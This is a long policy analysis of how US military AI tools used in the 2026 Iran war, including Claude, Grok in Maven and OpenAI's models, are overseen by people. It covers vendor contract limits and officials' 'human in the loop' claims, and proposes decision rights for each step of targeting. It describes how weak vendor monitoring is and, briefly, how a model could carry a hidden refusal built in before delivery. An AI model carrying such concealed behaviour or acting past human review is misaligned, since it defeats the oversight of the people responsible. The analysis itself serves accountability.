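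In the same memo, Hegseth also required vendors to be able to deliver their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and told officials to develop a benchmark of "model objectivity" to use when choosing models. The six-page memo does not require human review. The 30-day rule could make such review harder, because planners learn from experience where a model tends to go wrong, and a new model may go wrong elsewhere.

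A contract with an "any lawful use" term requires no human control beyond what the law and Pentagon policy already require. For weapons, that policy includes Directive 3000.09. For most planning software, the only requirements are the law of war and a set of general principles, neither of which specifies how much of a draft a planner should check.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that Congress and the president, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the country fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that commanders face uncertainty when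 a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

These are good reasons not to let vendors set the limits, but they don't explain why the Pentagon shouldn't set some itself. It could order software that holds back a target nomination until a named officer has opened the supporting intelligence. This would give the vendor no say over operations, and an "any lawful use" clause would not prevent the Pentagon from ordering it.

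### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of a dispute over such terms. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the company's policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

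Both limits did more than repeat the law, so they created real duties, but they were narrow. As the court described them, a headquarters could have used Claude to draft a campaign plan, or to rank targets for an officer to approve, without breaching either one. Anthropic was contesting whether a machine could kill by itself, not how carefully people review its suggestions.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible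 consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI made possible practices that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called the concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial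 activity with the company.

Michael wrote in his justification that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions. If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the arrangement would have put a company executive in the loop for exceptions, and the Pentagon was right to object, because an officer facing an attack cannot wait for the company to answer a call. But that objection applies only to the real-time call, and the two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance.

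Anthropic had almost no way to enforce the policy, which the court described as "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model after delivery. The version of Claude made for national security users recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything. If a unit had broken either limit, the company would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a news report.

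### Where the case stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and the challenges went to two courts. On August 27, 2026, the California court held the designation under one law unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

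The judges disagreed partly about motive. In an April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract. The California court thought the refusal alone would not have led to such a punishment. It pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. It also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still writing "I think we are very close here" about a deal.

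The two courts also emphasized different technical risks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". The California court relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could not alter a model once the Pentagon had it. Both can be true because a company could build a hidden refusal into a model before delivering it. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, however, and the California court noted that the government never explained in the record why those tests would miss such a refusal.

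For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. A win would not restore Anthropic's limits, because the Pentagon can buy from companies with fewer conditions. The California court itself accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

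### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It published part of the text the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added language on March 2. The table lists the main provisions and shows whether each creates a duty beyond existing rules and whether the vendor could tell if the Pentagon violated it.

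| Provision | New duty? | Could the vendor tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | No; it gives permission, and the protocols are unnamed | No, without knowing which protocols apply |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or policy "requires human control" | No | In part, from what users ask the model to do |
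| No assuming of other high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | No | Rarely; approval can happen outside the model |
| Testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment | Probably not, unless the directive changes | Only if the Pentagon shares the results |
| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | Probably | In part; a prompt may not reveal its purpose |

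OpenAI's summary of the weapons term is stronger than the term itself. The company lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. In the contract, the ban applies only where another rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI could argue that the directive requires human control because it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Pentagon could answer that its officials had found the level appropriate for the weapon in question. The clause provides no way to resolve that disagreement.

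The provision on high-stakes decisions is the most relevant to planning. A commander normally has to approve an operation order, so the Pentagon could not let the model issue one by itself, although a commander who signed the order without reading it would satisfy the provision. The Pentagon could let the model choose the intelligence, write the options and discard the alternatives, because none of those steps ordinarily needs formal approval.

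OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether later rule changes would affect the contract. The company says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its systems must stay within current standards even if the government later loosens them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), an analysis published by the AI company Answer.AI, contends that "lawful purposes" ordinarily means whatever is lawful when the customer uses the product. The critics have the better case on the weapons provision, which refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. OpenAI's reading is more plausible for the sentence on testing, which gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023. The disagreement could have practical consequences because Trump ordered the directive revised three months after the deal.

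The March 2 surveillance language is the strongest in the published text. The Pentagon accepts that the ban covers deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially purchased data, a practice that existing law restricts much less than wiretapping. But the ban covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so OpenAI's clause does not address Anthropic's earlier worry that a model might gather more than its user intended. OpenAI also reports an assurance that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency will not use its services without a new agreement. Someone with access to the list of users could easily check this.

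### What a vendor can see

OpenAI argues that its safeguards depend less on these words than on how it delivers the model. It runs the model on cloud servers, keeps control of its "safety stack", and uses classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and answers and flag forbidden ones. It says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon has not crossed its red lines. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the California court quoted. He wrote about OpenAI as a competitor, on the day it won the work Anthropic had lost. The arrangement does give OpenAI a chance, which Anthropic lacked, of noticing if users asked the model to pick targets for a drone.

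It would have much more trouble noticing a failure of human review. Suppose a planning cell asks for four courses of action and sends one to the general ten minutes later. The request is lawful and looks routine to a classifier. Any checking of the underlying reports would happen at desks and on other systems inside a classified headquarters, so the Pentagon itself would have to record whether anyone opened them.

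OpenAI also says it will keep its own cleared staff "in the loop", but it doesn't name any step that cannot proceed without them. It says its engineers will help the government and its safety researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds like technical support and later oversight. A larger role would be odd, since the Pentagon had just denounced Anthropic for allegedly wanting a say in operations.

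The company's other assurance is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to fight after losing its data link, but it does not limit planning or target selection at a headquarters, where staff can easily use a cloud model.

The published clauses do not name anyone to judge whether the Pentagon has complied. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement after a violation, as with any contract, but it would first have to detect the violation and then be willing to lose the business. Anthropic warns in its rehearing petition, as summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A vendor that suspected officers were approving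 plans without reading them would have to weigh that risk before complaining.

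## What officials say in interviews, testimony and court filings

Officials who run or use the systems are best placed to describe the human role, because a vendor usually cannot see whether an officer has checked a plan. Several officials have described it since 2025, in settings ranging from a magazine interview to a lawsuit over air pollution. Their accounts differ a good deal, mainly because they cover different steps.

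### Intelligence reports, with and without people

In MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (April 2025), two junior officers gave one of the more concrete accounts. Their unit, the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, tried out generative AI from the defense company Vannevar Labs while sailing in the Pacific in 2024. The unit used it on open-source intelligence, meaning unclassified material such as foreign news reports. Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models to translate and summarize foreign news. Captain Will Lowdon used them to help write the daily and weekly intelligence reports he gave his commanders. "We still need to validate the sources," he said.

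Lowdon named a specific task, checking sources, whereas the press releases for Thunderforge and Agent Network name none. But checking sources catches only some mistakes, because a summary can cite a genuine article and leave out its most important paragraph. An officer who needed the software to translate the article would have trouble noticing the omission. Lowdon did not explain how he validated a source or how often he found a problem.

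The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyzes satellite imagery and maps for the military and for policymakers. In June 2025 its head at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that some of its intelligence products, standardized ones that software fills in and distributes, go out without a person checking them. According to Breaking Defense, he said that "no human hands" take part in "that particular template and that particular dissemination".

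Whitworth's statement is unusually easy to check, because a single analyst who edited one of these products would disprove it. It is also less alarming than it may sound, because people designed the template and a fixed format limits what the software can get wrong. The National Defense University analysts who accept "upstream design authority" as meaningful human involvement might well accept this arrangement. Still, the officer who receives such a product is the first person who can question it, and probably knows less about the imagery than the agency's analysts. If that officer uses it to nominate a target and a commander approves the strike, another official can truthfully say that a human made the decision.

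### An unnamed official on ranking targets

In March 2026 an anonymous defense official described to MIT Technology Review how chatbots could help with targeting. Staff would give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, based on factors such as where aircraft were. People would then be responsible for checking the results. The official gave this as an example of how the process might work and would not confirm that the military was already doing it.

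In this account, the human check comes after the model has ranked the targets. The official did not describe what the check would involve. Checking a ranking is harder than checking a single target, which an officer can do by opening its file. To confirm that the third target on a list of forty belongs ahead of the thirtieth, the officer has to compare the two, and a full check would mean looking at all forty. An officer who examined only the first ten could catch a bad target among them but would miss a more urgent one that the model had placed near the bottom.

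### "Final decisions" in the war with Iran

During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who was in command as head of US Central Command, made a more specific promise than the Pentagon's press office had. He said in a video on March 11 that people would "always make final decisions" about which targets to hit, which to leave alone and when to fire. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that he posted the same statement on X. US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, DefenseScoop reported, and Cooper credited AI tools with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds.

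Cooper specified which decision humans make, so this is one of the clearest public claims about the human role. An investigator could disprove it by finding one strike that no person had decided on. The word "final" implies that there are earlier decisions, which Cooper's promise does not cover.

The promise that humans will decide what not to shoot is harder to keep than the promise about what to shoot, because an officer has to approve a strike before it happens, but a target can drop out of consideration without anybody deciding to spare it. In a passage quoted by The Debrief (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, say that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets per hour. At that rate, the software would have produced 5,500 targets in less than six hours, while US forces took twelve days to hit that many. If the rate was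 typical and not a brief peak, someone or something set aside most of the candidates. Cooper did not explain how much of that filtering people did.

On April 16 Cooper made a broader claim, having just returned from visiting troops in the region. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mentioned the trip when introducing him at a Pentagon briefing, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Cooper said he had met teams who used AI every day to sift through large amounts of information and speed up decisions. He added that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. He was now extending his March promise of human control over a decision to a process that, as he described it, was largely sorting data. Software is useful for that work because people do not have to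 handle each item. If Cooper meant that a person acts before each item can move on, the claim is hard to believe. If he meant that people work alongside the software, it is true but much weaker than his March claim.

Others have since restated the promise in its narrow form. The moderator of *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, a panel discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, opened by saying that Cooper had noted that humans make "the final kinetic decisions", meaning decisions to use physical force. This summarizes the March video fairly but omits the larger claim Cooper made at the briefing.

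### The president, the vice president and the secretary

President Trump told Time magazine in early April that humans would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Trump could make that a rule for the whole military, whereas Cooper could do so only for his own command. But a human on the loop would satisfy the AI memorandum Trump signed two months later, and Directive 3000.09 does not ban weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Trump's statement fits the directive only if activating such a weapon counts as the lethal decision, even when nobody knows which target it will hit.

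The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Vice President JD Vance's May 28 commencement address at the US Air Force Academy in a letter to the armed services committees about AI and autonomous weapons, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group wants Congress to put limits into law, and objects that officials can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote. Speeches and interviews bind the government even less, since a president or vice president can depart from what they said without changing any written policy.

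Hegseth made the broadest claim on April 30, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the 2027 defense budget. He said that humans are kept in the loop when AI is involved in military decisions, according to PBS's *Hegseth and Caine face 2nd day of questioning on defense budget*. He was answering Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, who had asked whether the Pentagon still had the resources to protect civilians. Hegseth told him it had "every resource necessary." Earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had asked about strikes that had destroyed schools and hospitals, and why Hegseth had made a 90 percent cut to the division meant to help prevent them. He answered that the Pentagon had an "ironclad commitment" to preventing civilian deaths.

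Hegseth did not limit "military decisions" to strikes, so the phrase could also cover where to send fuel, which intelligence to pass on and which plan to recommend. His claim also did not answer what the senators had asked. Rounds had asked about resources, and Gillibrand about the specialists who help commanders avoid hitting civilians. A commander who approves a strike depends on other people to find out that a building is a school. With fewer of them, the commander would still be in the loop but would know less. The senators already had an example of the risk, because a US strike had hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

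Military leaders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* offer a simpler test, which separates AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it. The test works well for extreme cases, such as a program that fetches a map (supporting) or one that launches a missile by itself (controlling). A model that ranks targets falls between the two. It cannot order a strike, but if officers usually follow its ranking, it strongly influences which strikes happen.

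### Stanley's written testimony

On May 14 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, appeared before a House Armed Services subcommittee. He said more about results than the other officials. In his written statement, he credited the teams behind Maven and a related data platform with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and to compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The statement does not use the phrase "human in the loop" or claim that people make the final decisions.

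Cooper and Stanley both described work that now takes seconds, but Cooper was referring to unspecified "processes" and Stanley to targeting. If Stanley meant the whole sequence from finding a target to approving a strike, nobody could have had time to read a file. He probably meant only part of it, such as searching data or matching a weapon to a target, because elsewhere in the statement he writes that the time needed to synchronize targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours. Stanley doesn't make clear which figure includes the human decision, which matters because a person could check a target in an hour but not in a few seconds.

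He also writes that in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, analysts sifted drone footage by hand, and "scaling operations meant scaling people". He presents the end of that constraint as an achievement, which it is for sifting footage, but software that finds more targets does not provide more people to check them. Stanley reports that Maven had more than 50,000 users, four times as many as before. That is well below the CSIS explainer's estimate of 80,000. Both figures would include people who use the system for logistics or only look at its map, so neither shows how many people could approve or reject a target.

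Stanley is more precise about how people worked with the original Project Maven, which began in 2017. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. The engineers thought that software could watch the footage instead and alert an analyst to look as soon as an object of interest appeared. Stanley gives no comparable description of what a Maven user did with the system's output in the war with Iran.

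Stanley also writes in the statement that defense staff had deployed more than 60,000 agents on the GenAI.mil platform, some of which give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". He describes these agents as replacing static manuals and does not say that targeting staff rely on them. If they do, one of the human checks on a strike may itself depend on generative AI, and a lawyer and a planner who asked similar models could make the same mistake. The platform had 1.2 million users and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people, or about one for every forty users.

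### The sworn declaration on Grok

A month later Stanley revealed more about generative AI in the war, in a sworn declaration for an environmental lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI in April for running 27 gas turbines without air permits in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines power a data center that xAI uses to train its Grok models. On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, partly on national security grounds, and attached Stanley's declaration.

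Stanley wrote that a version of Grok called the Grok Gov Model runs inside Maven and supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The Debrief also quotes him as writing that, during the war, "MSS frontier workflows" (processes in the Maven Smart System that use the most advanced models) enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against "2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours. He said this showed the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok had made possible.

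Grok's role grew as other people retold the example. Stanley wrote that the Maven workflows enabled the strikes. In the supporting memorandum published with the Justice Department's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), government lawyers wrote that Grok enabled them "through" Maven. The Debrief reported that Grok had fired thousands of missiles, but nothing in the quoted parts of the declaration supports that. Maven lets a user order a strike, and Stanley did not write that Grok ordered any.

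Stanley's own sentence may give Grok too much credit, because "frontier workflows" could involve several models, and he wrote that four such models were capable of supporting national security work. One of the others may have been Anthropic's Claude. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reporting that US forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* states that Claude powered Maven before the Pentagon turned to other providers. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products had begun only the day before the war. Claude may therefore have contributed to the 2,000 strikes, and the declaration gives no way to separate its contribution from Grok's.

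The dates are also uncertain. C4ISRNET took the 96 hours to be the first four days of combat, but Middle East Eye's *US used Musk’s Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) points out that Stanley gave no specific dates, so readers cannot tell whether the period includes the strike on the school. The figures imply an average of one target about every three minutes, though the number of reviewers is unknown.

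Stanley also wrote that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, which he equated to 1.5 billion words or as many as six million pages. (Tokens are the fragments of text that language models take in and produce.) Much of that is presumably material that models process so that people don't have to read it. The figure shows how heavily the military uses these tools for classified work, but not how many of the models' answers anyone compared with the original reports.

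### What an oath adds

Before Stanley's declaration, the administration had not directly admitted using Musk's AI in the war, according to Middle East Eye. Cooper had spoken of "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming one. In a few paragraphs for a court, Stanley named the model, the system it runs in and the kinds of work it supports, and gave a number of strikes linked to it. A witness who knowingly lies in a sworn declaration risks prosecution for perjury, so Stanley's account deserves more weight than a statement in a video.

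The setting also gave Stanley a reason to emphasize the software. The government was arguing that the country would be less safe if xAI lost power for its data center, which depended on Grok being important. According to Utility Dive, he warned that any obstacle to improving Grok would impair the Pentagon's ability to "keep pace with adversaries". Cooper was speaking to the public in the middle of a war and had a reason to emphasize people. Both men could be honest and still give their audiences very different ideas of how much the software did.

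Sworn statements can go untested in court. In its memorandum, the Justice Department argued that the government's reasons for seeking dismissal "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss" the case, and that judges should not review such reasons. Under that argument, the court would not need to examine what Stanley wrote about Grok. Even at a hearing, the NAACP's lawyers would have had little reason to ask how officers checked the model's output, because their case was about air pollution.

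The passages of the declaration quoted in the memorandum and in news reports do not mention those officers. C4ISRNET notes that Stanley did not elaborate on how military operators used Grok. He disclosed what the software helped to achieve, and Cooper had promised that people would make the final decisions, but neither explained what passed between the software and the person deciding, such as whether Grok summarized reports about a target, recommended the target, or ranked it against others.

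Middle East Eye quotes Stanley as warning that in an armed conflict there is a "significant likelihood" of an immediate and substantial increase in demand for Grok. This bears on Cooper's promise because it means the Pentagon expects its staff to use the model most when they are busiest and have the least time to check its output.

### Which statements fit together

The table compares the statements about Iran. "None reported" means that neither the published quotations nor the news accounts describe a procedure for human review.

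| Speaker and date (2026) | Setting | Decision or step covered | Review procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, March 11 | Video update | Final decisions on what to shoot and when | None reported |
| Trump, early April | Magazine interview | Lethal decisions | None reported |
| Cooper, April 16 | Pentagon briefing | "This process", after describing how AI sifts information | None reported |
| Hegseth, April 30 | Senate budget hearing | Military decisions that involve AI | None reported |
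| Stanley, May 14 | Written statement to a House subcommittee | No particular human decision; gives results and speed | None |
| Stanley, June 15 | Sworn declaration | No particular human decision; Grok's support for targeting and other work | None reported |

Cooper's March statement and Stanley's declaration can both be true. Suppose that Grok reads intelligence reports and drafts a summary of each possible target, Maven matches weapons to the targets, and an officer approves each strike. A human would have made the final decision, as Cooper said, and the software would have made the pace possible, as Stanley said. But if a spokesperson quoted Cooper in reply to a question about Grok's role, the quote would be accurate about the officer's approval and leave out the summaries Grok drafted.

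Hegseth's claim is harder to reconcile with the rest, because he did not restrict it to strikes. The geospatial agency sends out some intelligence products without anyone handling them. His claim could still be true if releasing such a product does not count as a military decision, although releasing intelligence plainly affects what commanders do. In September 2026 Stanley told a cybersecurity conference that the Pentagon was also using Maven for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The war had also exposed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock. If software forecast that a certain missile would run out, planners might drop an operation before any commander heard of it. Cooper's and Trump's promises would not cover that choice,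 since nobody would be deciding whether to shoot, but Hegseth's would still require a person to act somewhere between the forecast and the dropped plan.

### Army Cyber Command's changing line

Of these accounts, only the one from Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, includes a procedure for changing the human role. His command operates and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries. He said, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army in Washington on October 12, 2026, as reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026).

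"Right now" is an important qualification because Cooper and Trump both used the word "always", while Eubank described a stage that his command expects to move beyond for some tasks. Staff watch agents carry out routine work, and a governance board within the command then decides whether an agent may keep doing a task without human intervention. Eubank said that his headquarters works out daily and weekly "what we should let them do on their own". He named a body and the decision it makes, which is much more than the other officials offered. He did not describe what an agent has to demonstrate first, or whether the board would put a person back in the loop after a mistake.

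His description of the current stage is also looser than "human in the loop" suggests. Ceder reports that every team of AI agents checks in with its human team daily and does not operate alone. A human is in the loop for the next step if the agents have to stop at the check-in until someone approves it, but if they keep working and only report what they have done, humans are overseeing the work after the fact. Eubank said that an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, a daily check-in would cover about three months of an officer's work.

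The board could release an agent without contradicting Cooper or Trump, as long as the agent's task involved no decision to use lethal force. Hegseth's claim would be harder to defend. If the board approved an unsupervised agent that decided which alerts on an Army network deserved attention, AI would be involved in a military decision with no human in the loop.

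## Which decisions are left to people

Army Cyber Command's governance board decides, task by task, what an agent may do without a person. A command could do the same for agents that work on targets, plans and intelligence reports, but it would first have to break the work into steps and assign decision rights for each one. A decision right is a named role's authority to make, block or reverse a particular decision. The command would have to specify who holds each right, what that person can stop or undo, and what happens if nobody acts.

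Officials rarely mention what happens if nobody acts, though it can change the human role. Suppose an agent sends a list of possible targets to an officer who is busy on the phone. If the list waits for the officer, a human is in the loop for that step. If it goes to the next step automatically after ten minutes, the human is only on the loop, even though the officer has the same screen and button.

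### Nine steps, from sources to assessment

The table divides an agent's work into nine steps and gives an example of a decision right for each. The examples are invented because the announcements of Agent Network and Thunderforge contain no decision rights.

| Step | Who could hold the right | Power to block or reverse | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Senior intelligence officer | Add or remove a source and rerun the search | The agent keeps to the last approved list |
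| Detecting an event | Watch analyst | Reject an alert, or raise one the agent missed | The alert stays marked "unconfirmed" |
| Discarding items | Watch supervisor | Restore an item | The item stays in a holding file |
| Ranking | Chief of targeting | Move an item or change the criteria | The list does not go forward |
| Drafting options | Chief of plans | Return a draft or add an option | Drafts stay in the planning cell |
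| Recommending | Chief of staff | Withhold the recommendation | The commander sees the options unranked |
| Approval | Commander | Refuse, or ask for other options | No order goes out |
| Execution | Officer controlling the mission | Abort | The approval expires at a set time |
| Assessment | Analyst with no part in the strike | Reject the software's damage estimate | The target stays "unassessed", with no second strike |

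Some of these steps may not need a person every time. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the National Defense University, proposes giving AI more latitude to gather and classify intelligence, while requiring immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval for any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. Both proposals put people where a mistake does the most direct harm, but their approval comes after the agents have chosen and discarded sources. The Brazilian design partly addresses this by requiring a justification that can be traced to the data consulted, which lets the person approving a recommendation check what the agents used but not what they ignored.

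An agent may also miss a source that nobody meant to exclude. CSET, the Georgetown University center that published *Beyond Targeting*, found that much of the data that decision-support tools need exists only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself. An agent that cannot open those files will leave them out, so the officer responsible for sources would need a list of what the agent failed to reach as well as what it searched.

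At the execution step, an approval can go out of date. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the approval still allows the drones to hunt them one by one. If it expired when the formation broke up, someone would have to decide again. The last step, assessment, informs the next round of strikes. If software wrongly reports that a missile launcher survived, the launcher may go back onto the target list.

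The Pentagon already assigns roles like these when people do the work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, sets out the responsibilities of commanders' staffs and of the board that coordinates targeting. Another manual, 230 pages long, covers how staff identify and develop targets before anyone approves them. According to FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, the manual warns that carelessness at that stage can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions". Adding an AI agent's steps to documents like these would extend normal practice.

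### What "select" and "every decision" cover

The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. "Strike" is clear enough, but "select" has a narrow and a broad meaning.

The glossary of Directive 3000.09 defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that in military doctrine it is a long process of narrowing. In the NATO version, staff identify and describe a possible target, put it on a candidate list, check the intelligence behind it and review whether an attack would be lawful. Depending on the result, the target goes on a list of valid targets, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Staff then nominate and rank the valid targets, and those that are approved go on a final prioritized list. Before firing, the unit must confirm that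 what it is about to attack is the target on the list. Sari writes that a machine could in principle perform any of these activities, and that existing systems automate some of them but never the whole process.

If "select" means only the final choice, the denial does not cover the earlier steps of nominating, ranking and discarding targets, which the announcement does not mention. An agent could discard a hundred candidates without "selecting" any. It could also fail to recognize that a building is a clinic and belongs on the no-strike list. Few people would call that error selecting a target, but it could determine whether the clinic is hit.

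If selection has Sari's broader sense, the Pentagon's denial commits it to much more, because an agent that filters candidates is already taking part in selection. The Pentagon would then have to show that a person acts at each of those stages. The Department of War also says that Agent Network "yields faster identification", and the directive uses the word "identification" to define selection. This claim is consistent with the denial only if the agents identify things of interest and people decide which of them to engage.

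The order of selecting and sorting also matters. The directive lists "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, so the operator selects the targets and the weapon then sorts them. An agent that presents a commander with options probably sorts them first, and the commander then picks from those that remain. The directive's list is not exhaustive, and it probably does not cover Agent Network, but a reader who relied on the directive to understand "select" could easily get the order backwards.

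Perez, reporting the launch for MeriTalk, writes that the network will recommend courses of action and that its first uses will include "predictive targeting". That could mean forecasting where a known missile launcher will drive next, or forecasting which buildings will become worth attacking, which is much closer to choosing targets. Perez also describes the people involved as having "supervisory roles", a weaker role than being in charge of every decision.

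Commanders could realistically be in charge of every decision if they delegated most of them. A commander could give the intelligence officer control of the sources and the chief of targeting control of the ranking, while keeping the power to overrule both. Human headquarters already work this way. If commanders did this, an inspector could check the claim by asking for the written delegation and looking for steps assigned to nobody, but the Pentagon does not describe any delegation. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, similarly warns in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) of a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

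*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets. The Pentagon has not released the text. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes a phrase from it about "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that a human will no longer always pull the trigger. The phrase suggests that, for some steps, the system will go ahead unless a person stops it. But the phrase alone does not support Wondrasek's conclusion, since the "actions" could include pointing a satellite or opening a file on a possible target.

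### Permission to release an intelligence report

When an agent writes intelligence reports, the most important authority is the authority to release them. A mistake stays in the office that made it until the report is released, and then other headquarters may base plans on it. Release requires judging whether the report is sound and whether the recipients may see it, and a command could assign these judgments to different people.

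Software is already helping with the second judgment. Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS describes a Maven feature for sharing intelligence with allies. It processes requests, includes a library of disclosure policy that runs on a language model, and automatically sends "releasable products" to partner networks. If an officer has already marked a product as releasable, the software only delivers it. But if the officer relies on the model's reading of the policy to mark it, the model has considerable influence over who gets the report. CSIS reasonably expects the feature to speed up a notoriously slow process, but does not say who marks products as releasable.

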